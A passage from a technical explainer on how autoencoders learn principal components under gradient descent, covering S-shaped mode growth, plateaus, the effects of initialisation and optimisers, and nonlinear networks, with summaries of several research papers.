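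Both methods are slow because putting the components in the wrong order barely raises the loss. With penalties of 0.05 and 0.1, swapping x₁ and x₂ raises it by only about 0.001, whereas replacing x₂ with x₃ raises it by about 3. Training therefore reaches the right subspace quickly, but the code then rotates into place slowly because the loss is nearly flat along the rotation. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, in which the loss curves at least 36,000 times as sharply in this example, so each step of the rotation is tiny.

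Heavier and more widely spaced penalties would make the valley steeper, but they would also shrink the components more. Bao and colleagues found that the penalties best suited to this last stage can slow the earlier ones. With nested dropout, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is more than 8(k − 1)², or 2,888 for k = 20, even with the best choice of how often to keep each entry.

They avoided the valley by adding a small explicit rotation of the code to each update. The rotation reduces the correlations between code entries without affecting the reconstruction loss. When the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, this method differs from Sanger's rule by only one extra term. In tests on artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, it worked much better on wide codes than unequal penalties or nested dropout. With the widest codes, neither of those came close to the correct axes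 within 50,000 passes through the data, even when trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that sped them up on narrower codes.

All k leading components can already be present in the reconstruction while the code is still rotating, so this delay differs from learning a minor component late. Bao and colleagues point out that the training and validation losses barely show the problem.

### Ordered codes in nonlinear networks

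In a nonlinear autoencoder, the variance of a code entry means little by itself, because the encoder can divide the entry by a thousand and the decoder can undo the change. A penalty on variance would therefore shrink the code without ordering its entries. *PCAE* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding two terms to the reconstruction loss.

One term penalises the variance of each code entry, with a weight that rises from the first entry to the last. If x₁ and x₂, with variances 9 and 4, had weights of 0.5 and 1, the penalty would be 0.5 × 9 + 4 = 8.5. In the opposite order it would be 0.5 × 4 + 9 = 11, so the penalty is lower when the entry with the most variance goes first. The other term makes distances between codes match distances between inputs, measured along the curved surface on which the data lie. This stops the encoder from shrinking the code to avoid the first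 penalty.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of artificial images, one generated from four varying factors and the other from five. They gave the network 16 code entries and counted how many were needed to reach 99% of the code's variance. The counts were exactly 4 and 5 in every run, while a nonlinear method based on the same idea as nested dropout averaged 7.4 and 6.2. Both added terms were necessary for this result. The counts were 12.8 and 14.4 with only the variance term, and 9.8 and 10 with only the distance term.

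For real images, the count depends heavily on the threshold. For photographs of faces, raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% increased the average count from 16 to 27. Zhan and colleagues note that subtle expressions and fine textures may contribute so little variance that they are almost indistinguishable from noise.

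## Why the leading components are learned first

Under gradient descent, a linear autoencoder learns each principal component at a speed proportional to its variance. If the weights start small, the network learns the leading components first, and if the variances are well separated, the loss falls in steps with plateaus between them. The network may still learn a missing component after a plateau, provided the code is wide enough and no penalty removes it.

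### The equation for one mode

As in the analysis of the L2 penalty, let b and a be the encoder's and decoder's weights for one component, and call the returned fraction u = ab the strength of the mode. The formulas are simplest if the loss is half the average squared error, ½E‖x − x̂‖², and the halving affects only the speed of training. The mode contributes ½λ(1 − u)² to this loss. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the two weights at the rates

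da/dt = λb(1 − u) and db/dt = λa(1 − u),

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each weight's rate is proportional to the other weight, so neither moves much while both are tiny. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the strength obeys

du/dt = 2λu(1 − u).

At first u grows exponentially at the rate 2λ, and it levels off as it approaches 1. Starting from a small strength u₀, it follows an S-curve:

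u(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/u₀ − 1)e^(−2λt)).

The mode reaches half strength at

t = ln(1/u₀ − 1) / (2λ).

The starting strength u₀ affects the half-time much less than the variance does, because u₀ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the half-time, while reducing the variance by the same factor makes the half-time a thousand times longer.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived a closely related curve for two-layer linear networks that learn to predict targets from whitened inputs. They found that the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to the strength of the relationship between input and target, apart from a logarithmic factor. Pretorius and colleagues adapted the analysis to autoencoders, where the variance λ of each component determines how fast the network learns it.

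The equation treats each mode separately, which is exact only if the starting weights are aligned so that no two components share a direction in the code. From any other start, the modes interact. Saxe and colleagues showed that these interactions push different modes towards perpendicular directions in the code. When they trained networks from small random weights on 32 inputs with 1,000 features each, the modes grew much as the formula predicts. Pretorius and colleagues also found good agreement for linear autoencoders trained on 50,000 handwritten digits, with a code width of 256, and on 30,000 small colour photographs, with a code width of 512. They tracked components from the 1st to the 32nd.

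### Four half-times

Suppose the network in the running example has k = 4 and every mode starts at u₀ = 0.001. The formula gives these times:

| Direction | Variance | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| x₂ | 4 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| x₃ | 1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| x₄ (rare pattern) | 0.0396 | 59 | 87 | 115 |

Each mode passes 90% of its final strength before the next one reaches 10%. At a learning rate of 0.01, x₁ reaches half strength after about 40 steps, and x₄, the rare scratch pattern, after about 8,700. If scratches appeared on 2% of the parts instead of 1%, x₄ would reach half strength after about 4,400 steps.

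The loss plateaus for a long time before the network learns x₄, so training looks finished. At t = 10, the network reproduces the first three coordinates almost perfectly but only 0.2% of the rare pattern. The FVU is 0.28%, and another 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would lower the loss by less than 0.04%. A designer who stops training when the loss levels off would stop around this point. Even at t = 50, the network reproduces only 5% of the pattern.

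### Late or lost

A network with k = 3 also has an FVU of 0.28% at t = 10, but it never learns the fourth mode. If its three code units start on x₁, x₂ and x₃, the strength of x₄ stays at zero. Small random weights usually include a small x₄ component, but it decays as the three stronger modes fill the code. This follows from the critical points listed above, where the only stable solution keeps the leading components.

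The strength of x₄ differs noticeably between the two networks long before the loss does. With k = 4, it doubles about every 8.8 units of time during the plateau and takes about nine doublings to grow from 0.001 to one half. With k = 3, it does not keep growing. You can estimate the strength by regressing the reconstructed x₄ on the true x₄ at several points in training.

With the L2 penalty from the previous section, which can delete a mode even when the code is wide enough, the equation becomes

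du/dt = 2u(λ − μ − λu).

A small mode now grows at the rate 2(λ − μ) instead of 2λ. With μ = 0.05, this rate is negative for x₄, so its mode halves about every 33 units of time. If the penalty is slightly below the variance, the mode still grows, but more slowly.

Noise in the input lowers the final strength without this delay. With noise of variance 0.05, x₄ rises towards 44% and gets halfway there at about t = 77. An L2 penalty of 0.0221 gives the same final strength, but x₄ doesn't get halfway until about t = 174. Pretorius and colleagues saw this difference in their image experiments, where after 5,000 passes through the data, the networks with weight decay had finished learning fewer of the tracked components than the networks with noisy inputs.

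### A single matrix keeps the order but loses the plateaus

The S-curve comes from having two matrices. Suppose a single d × d matrix W maps the input directly to the reconstruction. Its modes obey

du/dt = λ(1 − u),

because no second weight multiplies the gradient. Starting from zero, each mode follows u = 1 − e^(−λt) and reaches half strength at t = ln 2/λ. The half-times in the running example are about 0.08, 0.17, 0.69 and 17.5. Their ratios are the same as before, and x₄ still takes 227 times as long as x₁.

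But with a single matrix, every mode starts growing at once. When x₁ reaches half strength, x₂ is at 27%, compared with 2% in the two-matrix network. By t = 10, the single matrix has recovered 33% of the rare pattern, x₄, while the two-matrix network has recovered 0.2%. Despite this progress, the loss still looks almost flat at that point because x₄ contributes so little to it.

When an autoencoder with a single matrix is trained on ordinary data, it learns different modes at different rates, which are set by the input variances. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) concluded in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that a single matrix learns essentially all modes at the same time, but their inputs were whitened, so the rate was the same in every direction and only the targets differed in strength.

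The same paper describes a side effect of learning modes in sequence. A network that learns the properties of animals and plants separates animals from plants first and birds from fish only later. In between, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls, although no training example supports it.

Autoencoders can make similar temporary errors. In the example of two exam scores with eigenvalues 8 and 2, a student might be 3 points above average on the first exam and exactly average on the second. An untrained network correctly returns almost zero for the second score. Once it has learned only that the scores rise together, it returns about 1.5 for both. With u₀ = 0.001, the error on the second score rises from almost zero to 1.46 before falling back, even though the average loss decreases throughout.

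Saxe and colleagues proved that a single matrix never makes such errors in their setting, but this result also depends on whitening. On the unwhitened exam scores, a single matrix starting from zero makes the same kind of error, which peaks at about 0.71.

### From one saddle to the next

Each plateau occurs as the network passes slowly near one of the saddle points described earlier. With k = 4, the network starts near the zero map, labelled 0000, and passes close to 1000, 1100 and 1110 before reaching 1111. Near each saddle, the learned components are in balance, and the strongest missing component is still too small to affect the loss.

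Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) made the idea of separate steps exact in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*. Smaller starting weights lengthen the time before each mode rises, but the rise from 10% to 90% always takes about 2.2/λ. The rises therefore look steeper as the starting weights shrink, if time is measured in units that grow with the delay. As the starting weights approach zero, each S-curve becomes a jump. Between the jumps of the jth and (j + 1)th components, the network's map is exactly the best one that a code width of j allows.

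Limited training time therefore acts much like a bottleneck. With u₀ = 0.001, the network has learned roughly the components with variance above 3.45/t by time t. The cut-off is 0.345 at t = 10, which excludes the rare pattern, and 0.0345 at t = 100, which includes it. This cut-off keeps falling as training continues, unlike the cut-off from a narrow code or a penalty.

Gidel and colleagues proved the result for linear autoencoders without whitening, for both gradient descent with a fixed step size and its idealised continuous version. They assumed the starting weights are aligned with the components. In a simulation, they generated 1,000 samples, each with 20 measurements, from five hidden factors of different strengths, and trained a two-matrix autoencoder and a single matrix on them. They tracked the sum of the singular values of each map, which for an autoencoder roughly equals the number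 of components it has learned. This sum rose almost in steps for the two-matrix network and smoothly for the single matrix.

Random starting weights are not aligned, but training can align them before the loss changes. While the weights are tiny, the reconstruction is negligible and the gradient equations reduce to

dA/dt = ΣBᵀ and dBᵀ/dt = ΣA.

Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that, along each component, A + Bᵀ grows in proportion to e^(λt) and A − Bᵀ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). The encoder therefore approaches the transpose of the decoder, and both turn towards the leading components. By t = 0.38, the weights along x₁ have grown about 32-fold and those along x₂ less than fivefold. With k = 1, a small random start therefore normally leads straight to the minimum at 5.04. Training would pass close to the saddle at 10.04 only if the starting weights contained almost no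 x₁.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed this early phase for whitened inputs and separate targets. They started the decoder at zero and gave the encoder small random weights with perpendicular rows. They proved that, as the starting scale shrinks to zero, the map's directions line up with the target's while the loss remains at its initial value. How quickly the leading j directions separate from the rest depends on the gap between the jth and (j + 1)th singular values of the target. The loss falls only after a delay proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale.

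They also studied networks whose inputs, outputs and code all grow large together. When there are many closely spaced singular values, the separate steps merge into a continuous sweep from the strongest to the weakest, and the loss falls smoothly. An autoencoder can therefore learn its components in order without plateaus in the loss. The sweep is sharp only when the starting weights are extremely small. For example, the simulation that compared the moving cut-off with the theory used a starting scale of 10⁻⁴⁰.

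The alignment theorem assumes whitened inputs, so it does not directly cover ordinary autoencoders. Martin and colleagues suggest that the early alignment should still occur without whitening, because the input covariance drops out of the relevant terms when the weights are tiny. They warn that the later order of learning could depend on the path of training if the inputs and the input–target relationship have different principal directions. These directions are the same in an autoencoder, which removes that obstacle but does not prove the result for random starts.

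### Random batches

In practice, training usually estimates the gradient from small random batches, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether the noise in these estimates disrupts the order in which components are learned. They approximated SGD by a continuous random process. For whitened Gaussian inputs and balanced, aligned weights, they derived a separate equation for each mode.

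If the targets contain no noise, the gradient noise along a mode vanishes both when the mode is absent and when the network has fully learned it. For two matrices, the formula predicts that this noise is strongest when the mode is at half its full strength. In principle, a burst of gradient noise along a direction could therefore show that the network is partway through learning it.

Experiments support this order. A six-layer linear network learned the five singular values of its target from largest to smallest with both full gradient descent and SGD, although SGD took longer. The qualitative pattern also held when the weights were not exactly balanced or aligned. The continuous approximation was less accurate on timing. In one comparison, SGD needed about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the approximation needed about 30.

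Corlouer and colleagues say they could probably replace the whitening assumption with the weaker condition that the input covariance and the input–target covariance share their principal directions. Autoencoders meet this condition, but it is still a conjecture that the result holds under it.

### What the order depends on

The half-times follow the order of the variances only if the modes start at similar strengths. With x₁ at 0.001, x₂ would reach half strength first if it started above about 0.044. The rare pattern would need to start at about 0.43 to overtake x₃, so ordinary random differences between small weights are very unlikely to put it ahead. But a network could start with the pattern already learned from other data.

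Plateaus also require variances that are far enough apart. With u₀ = 0.001, one component must have about 1.9 times the variance of the next for its mode to pass 90% before the next reaches 10%. With u₀ = 0.000001, a factor of about 1.4 is enough. If two components have equal variance, the network learns them together.

Gidel and colleagues' guarantee for fixed step sizes also depends on the gaps. In the running example, it requires a learning rate below about 0.056. If x₂ had a variance of 8.9 instead of 4, the limit would fall to about 0.0006. Larger learning rates fall outside the guarantee but do not necessarily reverse the order in which the components are learned.

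**Large or unequal weights.** If a and b start at different sizes, the conserved difference c = a² − b² changes the equation for a mode to

du/dt = λ(1 − u)√(c² + 4u²).

With c = 0, this is the S-curve equation. When c is large, the square root is almost constant and the mode approaches 1 exponentially, as it does with a single matrix. With c = 10 in every mode and a start near zero, x₁ reaches half strength at about t = 0.008 and x₄ at about t = 1.75. The plateaus disappear, but x₄ still takes 227 times as long as x₁.

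Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) proved in *From Lazy to Rich* that learning curves change in this way from S-shaped to exponential as the layers become more unequal. They too assumed whitened inputs, and in that setting a very large difference between the layers makes the network learn all modes at the same rate. They note that large weights in both layers can have a similar effect. Without whitening, the equation above still implies that the leading components are learned first if the weights are aligned and c is the same in every mode. Large random weights are generally not aligned, so this argument does not guarantee the order for them.

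Common initialisation schemes can produce a large imbalance between the encoder and decoder weights. LeCun initialisation gives each weight a variance of one divided by the number of inputs to its unit. In an autoencoder for 784-pixel images with a code width of 16, the encoder's rows then start with a squared length of about 1 and the decoder's columns with about 49. The designer therefore has to choose the small, balanced start used in the theory. Dominé and colleagues' solution excludes bottlenecks, so it does not give the learning curve for this network.

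Whitening the data and training the autoencoder to reproduce the whitened version makes every variance 1, so no component is learned before the others. In the running example, all four modes would reach half strength at about t = 3.5. Whitening only the input and keeping the original data as the target preserves the order but brings the learning times closer together. Saxe and colleagues' formula then uses the standard deviations 3, 2, 1 and 0.199 as the strengths of the modes. If the map's strengths again start at 0.001, the half-times are about 1.3, 1.9, 3.5 and 13, so the rare pattern takes 10 times as long to learn as x₁, rather than 227 times.

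Adding linear layers makes the plateaus longer. With four equal weights per mode instead of two, the equation becomes du/dt = 4λu^1.5(1 − u). From the same starting strength of 0.001, x₄ reaches half strength at about t = 392 instead of 87. The components are still learned in the same order if the weights are aligned and balanced, but Martin and colleagues describe the timing of alignment and growth in deeper networks as an open problem.

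The proofs above concern plain gradient descent or approximations to SGD. Many engineers instead use Adam, an adaptive optimiser that divides each weight's step by an estimate of the recent size of its gradient. This could remove much of the speed advantage of high-variance components.

An extreme version of Adam keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. In the running example with aligned weights, each code unit handles one coordinate, so all four modes would grow together and reach full strength at the same time. This result depends on each weight belonging to a single component. If every measurement mixed several components, a weight's gradient would combine them, and the leading ones could again dominate. Real Adam also averages gradients over time, and those gradients contain noise from small batches. It is therefore only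 a conjecture that Adam weakens the order of learning in a typical autoencoder, and the half-times above do not reliably predict its training time.

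## Do nonlinear autoencoders follow the same order?

Autoencoders with one nonlinear hidden layer learn the leading principal components first, both on artificial data and on small photographs, but some deeper networks do not. A nonlinear network can also learn structure that has no place in this order because the covariance matrix doesn't capture it.

### One hidden layer

Refinetti and Goldt analysed networks that pass each code value through a nonlinear function g before decoding it:

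x̂ = v₁ g(w₁·x/√d) + … + v_k g(w_k·x/√d).

The w's are the encoder's weight vectors and the v's are the decoder's. For g they mostly used a sigmoidal function, which is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

Their artificial data are Gaussian noise plus a few directions, called spikes, with far more variance. The spikes' variance grows in proportion to d. Otherwise the noise, whose total variance also grows with d, would overwhelm them, and a network with only a few code values could do no better than guessing. Each training step uses a fresh sample.

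Following every weight would take 2kd equations, but each input affects the loss only through its projections onto the k encoder vectors and the k decoder vectors. For Gaussian data, the variances and covariances of these projections determine the average loss. Refinetti and Goldt derived equations for how these variances and covariances change during training, with a separate part for each principal component.

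In these equations, the component's eigenvalue multiplies every term that changes the encoder's weights along that component. The decoder's equation has an additional term, without the eigenvalue, that shrinks the decoder's weights in every direction. The linear network has this term too, since λb(1 − ab) is a growth term λb minus the product of a and the variance of the code. Along a spike, growth can exceed shrinkage. Along the noise directions, only the shrinking term matters, so the decoder's random starting weights there decay exponentially.

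The eigenvalue factor suggests that the network learns leading components first, but it does not prove this, because the other factors also differ between components. The simulations are more direct evidence. With d = 1,000, three spikes and k = 3, the loss of a sigmoidal network fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus. The plateau heights matched the PCA error for an increasing number of components, and the numerical solution of the equations followed the simulated curve closely. As in linear networks, the plateaus are distinct only if the eigenvalues are far enough apart.

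Refinetti and Goldt derive the equations using heuristic methods from statistical physics. Their abstract calls the equations "asymptotically exact", meaning exact as d grows without limit, but in the derivation they write that they "conjecture that they are exact" and leave the proof to future work.

Like a linear autoencoder, the network finds the principal subspace rather than the individual components. Refinetti and Goldt recovered the individual components by adapting Sanger's rule, so that each decoder unit trains only on the error left by itself and the units before it. The loss can rise temporarily during training, but its final value was the same as with ordinary training. They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, with k = 64. Using only the first five code units, the modified network reconstructed the original picture closely, while the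 ordinary network produced a mixture of trousers and a sweatshirt.

### How a nonlinear network reaches the PCA error

These networks have a linear decoder, so by the Eckart–Young theorem their error can't be lower than PCA's, however complicated the encoder is. They can match PCA's error only if the code is a linear function of the input, which means cancelling out their own nonlinearity.

A sigmoidal network does this by shrinking the encoder's weights until every code value falls on the straight part of the curve, and enlarging the decoder's weights to compensate. Suppose x₁ in the running example is Gaussian and one code unit encodes it. With an encoder weight of 1, the typical input to the sigmoid is 3, where the curve is almost flat, and even the best decoder weight leaves 19.6% of the variance of x₁ unexplained. With an encoder weight of 0.1, the best decoder weight leaves 0.11% unexplained.

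This slows the later part of training. In a simulation with one spike, Refinetti and Goldt saw the loss fall exponentially while the weights turned towards the leading component, then more slowly, as a power of time. The encoder's weights shrank roughly as t^(−1/6) and the decoder's grew roughly as t^(1/6).

A short calculation gives the same exponent. For small encoder weights, the unexplained share is proportional to the fourth power of the weight. The decoder weight a is inversely proportional to the encoder weight, so the excess loss is proportional to 1/a⁴ and its slope to 1/a⁵. If a grows at a rate proportional to 1/a⁵, it grows as t^(1/6), and the excess loss falls as t^(−2/3). Reducing the excess loss to a tenth therefore takes about 32 times as long. A sigmoidal network can stay slightly above the PCA error for a long time even if it has learned every component that its code has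 room for.

Tying the weights prevents this adjustment because the encoder's weights can't shrink while the decoder's grow. This raises the lowest possible loss in a sigmoidal autoencoder, though not in a linear one. A tied sigmoidal unit that handles only x₁ does best with a weight of about 2.6, which still leaves 29% of the variance unexplained. In Refinetti and Goldt's high-dimensional simulations, tied sigmoidal networks did barely better than chance.

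ReLU networks have a different problem, since a ReLU unit is linear only for positive inputs. Two units with opposite weights can act as one linear unit, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, but this uses two code values for one component. Refinetti and Goldt's ReLU networks without trained biases generally did about as well as PCA with half as many components.

Training the encoder's biases fixed most of this. The biases became large and positive, which kept the units on their linear side for nearly all inputs. The decoder also multiplies these biases, which adds a constant to the output and leaves a small error. An output bias could cancel this constant, but these networks had none. Only the ReLU networks with both separate weights and trained biases came close to the PCA error.

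### The same networks on photographs

The equations might not apply to real photographs, which are not Gaussian. Refinetti and Goldt tested this on 10,000 greyscale 32 × 32 images of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. They put the images' covariance matrix into the equations and accurately predicted the loss curves of sigmoidal networks with k = 2, 4 and 6 throughout training. Training also slowed down when the loss was near the PCA errors for intermediate numbers of components, which suggests that the networks were learning the components in sequence.

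In another test, they trained networks from identical starting weights on either the photographs or Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix. The loss curves were almost indistinguishable for linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks with code widths of 4, 64 and 128. Judging by the loss, these networks used only the mean and covariance of the photographs, not edges, objects or any other structure.

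The theory also relies on particular scalings of the inputs and learning rates, but the main results did not depend on them. With plain SGD and k = 5, a sigmoidal network with separate weights reached the PCA error for five components, while one with tied weights did not reach the error for one component.

### Codes that follow a curve

With a nonlinear decoder, an autoencoder can reach a lower reconstruction error than PCA with the same number of dimensions. In the earlier example of points on a circle, one angle is enough to rebuild each point.

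A real network can only approximate the angle code, because it computes a continuous function and the angle has to jump from 360° back to 0° somewhere. Suppose the code follows the angle everywhere except on an arc of 0.1 radians, where it returns quickly to its starting value. If the circle has radius 1, the reconstructions of points on that arc sweep around the whole circle, with an average squared error of 2. About 1.6% of the points lie there, so the loss is about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for the linear code.

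Curved codes can also change the order of learning. Stretching the circle into an ellipse with points at (3 cos θ, sin θ) gives variances of 4.5 and 0.5 along its axes. From a small, balanced start, a linear network with k = 2 would learn the long axis nine times as fast as the short one, and one with k = 1 would never learn the short axis. A nonlinear network that has learned the angle reproduces both axes with one code value. The covariance matrix does not determine whether such a network learns the long axis first and then bends to fit the short one, or learns both together.

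### Components that improved together

Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, trained deep ReLU networks on magnets simulated with the Ising model. Each site of a grid holds a spin that points up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to agree. At low temperatures almost all the spins agree, and at high temperatures they are nearly random. The training set had 300,000 grids of 16 × 16 spins, at five temperatures around the transition between these two states, where patches of aligned spins occur in all sizes.

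The encoder and decoder each had 1, 4 or 16 fully connected hidden layers, with 256 to 1,024 units per layer. The code width was 1, 8 or 64. All 972 training runs used Adam for 100,000 steps.

Weinmann and Klopotek measured the reconstruction error along each of the top 13 principal components for the runs with a code width of 8 and a learning rate of 0.0001. According to their appendix, the networks learned the components "mostly simultaneously" rather than in order of variance.

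Their main analysis, by spatial scale, does show an order. They averaged the spins over square blocks of various sizes and compared these averages between the inputs and the reconstructions. The networks generally learned the average of the whole grid, known as the magnetisation, before local averages. In one run they followed closely, the reconstructions after about 700 steps were uniform grids with the right magnetisation, and the boundaries between patches appeared later.

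The two findings are hard to reconcile. If the statistics are the same at every site, the principal components are waves across the grid, and the uniform wave, which is the magnetisation, should have the most variance. That should have put it ahead of the other twelve. The study does not explain why the component analysis does not show this clearly.

With a code width of 8, the shallower networks also departed from the linear theory by becoming worse at reproducing the magnetisation while they were learning smaller patches. Linear networks with aligned weights never become worse at reproducing a leading component in this way. The effect was weaker with a code width of 64, so Weinmann and Klopotek attribute it to competition for space in the narrow code.

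Some of the deepest networks, with 16 hidden layers on each side and a high learning rate, learned almost nothing and returned nearly the same grid for every input. A single linear layer could have done better. A deep network can therefore fail to learn even the first component, despite a wide enough code and enough training time.

### Possible reasons

Equal variances probably explain part of the result. A wave with one cycle across the grid can run horizontally or vertically, and each direction has two versions a quarter of a cycle apart. All four have the same variance, so even a linear network would learn them together. Weinmann and Klopotek found groups of about four components with similar variance.

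This cannot explain why the first component did not stand out. According to the paper, one component explains 11% of the variance and eight explain 18%, so the next seven average 1% each. The gap may be larger. The paper gives a loss of about 0.25 for always returning the mean of the dataset and about 0.1 for returning each grid's own average. A grid's average is a linear code with k = 1, so the best single component must explain at least 60% of the variance. That contradicts the 11% figure, but with either figure the first component is far ahead of the second.

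Averaging over runs may have blurred the order. The published curves average runs with different starting weights, data orders and batch sizes. Weinmann and Klopotek found that such runs differ mainly in when their losses drop. If each run learned its components in clear steps but at different times, the average curves would be smooth and overlap.

Adam is another candidate. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, compared how several optimisers learn the modes of deep linear networks. If the optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient, the delay before a mode appears no longer grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. A simplified version of Adam lies in between, because Adam adds a small constant to the number it divides by, and modes whose gradients are smaller than this constant grow slowly again.

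These results assume aligned weights and, for Adam and the sign method, one mode per weight. The Ising networks break the second assumption because each pixel takes part in many waves. Other optimisers, such as Muon, equalise the speeds without that assumption. Muon, which developers now use to train some large models, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. *To Use or not to Use Muon* shows that an idealised version makes all modes of a linear network grow at the same speed until each reaches its target strength, so the modes with the weakest targets finish first. In an autoencoder every target strength is 1, so modes that started together would also finish together.

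Finally, the networks may have used curved codes. A linear network with eight code values could reproduce at most eight of the 13 components, but with a nonlinear decoder, one code value can move the output along several components at once, as on the ellipse. Weinmann and Klopotek did not test any of these explanations separately. Repeating the component analysis on single runs, with gradient descent instead of Adam, would help distinguish them.

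### A factor that the covariance does not show

Conde Mendes and colleagues use artificial data in which each sample has a visible factor f, which moves it along a direction u, and a hidden factor h, which moves it along another direction v. The rest is noise with variance 1 in every direction. In their main example, f follows a standard normal distribution. The hidden factor h is −√2 when f lies between −0.67 and 0.67, which happens half the time, and √2 otherwise.

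The two factors are uncorrelated, because f and −f are equally likely and come with the same h, so the products cancel. But they are dependent, since h is positive when f is far from zero, and the average of f²h is about 1.21. A last step rescales the data along v to have variance 1, the same as the noise. The covariance matrix then has an eigenvalue of 2 along u and 1 in every other direction, so PCA cannot distinguish v from noise, however many samples there are.

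The network has a single code unit with tied weights and no bias, x̂ = w g(w·x), up to scaling. With a ReLU unit, w turns towards v because the unit reproduces only the positive part of w·x. If w points along u, the positive and negative parts are equally large, so the network captures a variance of 1 out of 2. Because h is positive whenever f is large in either direction, tilting w slightly towards v makes the large positive values larger and moves the large negative values closer to zero. The resulting gain in captured variance is proportional to the tilt and the loss is proportional to its square, so a small enough tilt always increases the captured variance. In this example the best tilt is about 13°, which raises the captured variance from 1 to about 1.025.

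Conde Mendes and colleagues analysed early training for general activation functions, keeping the length of w fixed. At first w is random and has almost no overlap with either direction. Its overlap with u grows exponentially because of the extra variance along u. Its overlap with v then grows at a rate that depends on the square or cube of the overlap with u. The autoencoder therefore still learns the visible factor first, then learns the hidden factor through its dependence on the visible one.

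Which activations succeed depends on the lowest power of f that is correlated with h:

| Activation | Finds h if f² is correlated with it | Finds h if f³ is the lowest correlated power |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | no |
| tanh | not in general | yes |
| ReLU | yes | not in general |
| ELU, Swish, GELU, sigmoid | yes | yes |
| Quadratic | no | no |

The loss depends on the activation g only through g(z)² − 2zg(z). For tanh, this function is the same for z and −z, so it lacks the term needed to detect the dependence on f². For ReLU, it is −z² when z is positive and zero otherwise. Its symmetric part, −z²/2, lacks the fourth-order term needed to detect the dependence on f³. A quadratic unit does not find even the visible factor in a reasonable time.

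"Yes" means that the overlap rises clearly above chance, not that the network recovers v exactly. Simulations with 2,000 dimensions agreed with the predictions for the first column. The nonlinear networks that found the hidden factor needed more samples to find the visible factor than the linear network did.

They also had a higher loss on new data, as expected with a linear decoder. The ReLU unit loses the negative half of the signal and gives up a little variance by tilting, so it captures a variance of about 1.025, compared with 2 for the linear network. Despite its lower loss, the linear network's code predicted the sign of a sample's position along v no better than chance, while the codes that had picked up h did much better.

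The network finds h partly because it cannot get its error as low as PCA's. If the ReLU unit had its own decoder weights, and biases on the code and output, it could operate entirely in the range where ReLU is linear, as Refinetti and Goldt's units did. Its best possible solution would then be the projection onto u, which contains nothing of v. A nonlinear activation alone therefore does not make an autoencoder keep hidden structure.

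Conde Mendes and colleagues mainly studied a single code unit. When they added a second, the loss fell for every activation they tried, but the overlap with the hidden direction shrank slightly.

### Where the order holds

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, provide further evidence. The networks inside them, called denoisers, learn to recover a clean image from a noisy one, as a denoising autoencoder does, though usually without a bottleneck. Wang and Pehlevan (2025) found in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* that the training time a linear diffusion model needs to generate the right variance along a component is roughly inversely proportional to that variance.

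Noise makes the components' learning rates more similar if the denoiser is a single matrix, because each rate is then proportional to λ + s², where s² is the noise variance. With s² = 1, the rates in the running example are in the ratio 10 : 5 : 2 : 1.04, so the rare pattern takes about 10 times as long to learn as x₁, instead of 227 times. With two matrices, the exponential rate depends only on λ, so noise doesn't reduce the ratio. Real diffusion models use many noise levels, including very low ones.

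Wang and Pehlevan found the same order in deep nonlinear denoisers with fully connected layers, on both Gaussian data and natural images, so depth and nonlinearity are not enough to remove it. They suggest this order may explain why generated images can have the right overall shape but the wrong details, such as malformed letters or finger joints.

In convolutional U-Nets, a common design for image denoisers, many components instead emerged almost at once. Each convolutional filter covers a small patch of the image and applies the same weights at every position. Wang and Pehlevan traced the difference to the small patches, not the shared weights. In their linear analysis, sharing weights speeds up learning but keeps the order when the filters are as wide as the whole image. Small patches cannot explain the Ising result, because those networks were fully connected.

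Seeing reconstructed images become sharper is weaker evidence. Hu and Príncipe (2026), in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, report that an autoencoder's reconstructions go from coarse to fine in stages. They also found that a set of singular values converges in sequence, but those values measure statistical dependence of any kind, not variance. Neither observation shows that the network learned its principal components in order.

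| Network | Data | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, separate weights (Refinetti and Goldt) | Gaussian data with spikes, CIFAR-10 | Leading components first |
| Deep fully connected denoisers (Wang and Pehlevan) | Gaussian data, natural images | Leading components first |
| Convolutional U-Nets (Wang and Pehlevan) | Natural images | Many components almost at once |
| Deep ReLU autoencoders with Adam (Weinmann and Klopotek) | Ising grids | Top 13 components mostly together, but magnetisation before local detail |
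| One tied nonlinear unit (Conde Mendes and colleagues) | Two dependent, uncorrelated factors | Visible factor first, then the hidden one if the activation allows |

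## Rare patterns and low-variance directions are not the same thing

A rare pattern occurs in few samples, and a low-variance direction is one along which the data spread little. The scratch in the running example is rare and has low variance, but a rare pattern can also have the largest variance in a dataset, and a pattern found in half the samples can have the smallest. The difference matters in anomaly detection, where engineers often assume that an autoencoder will reconstruct unusual inputs badly.

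### Size and frequency

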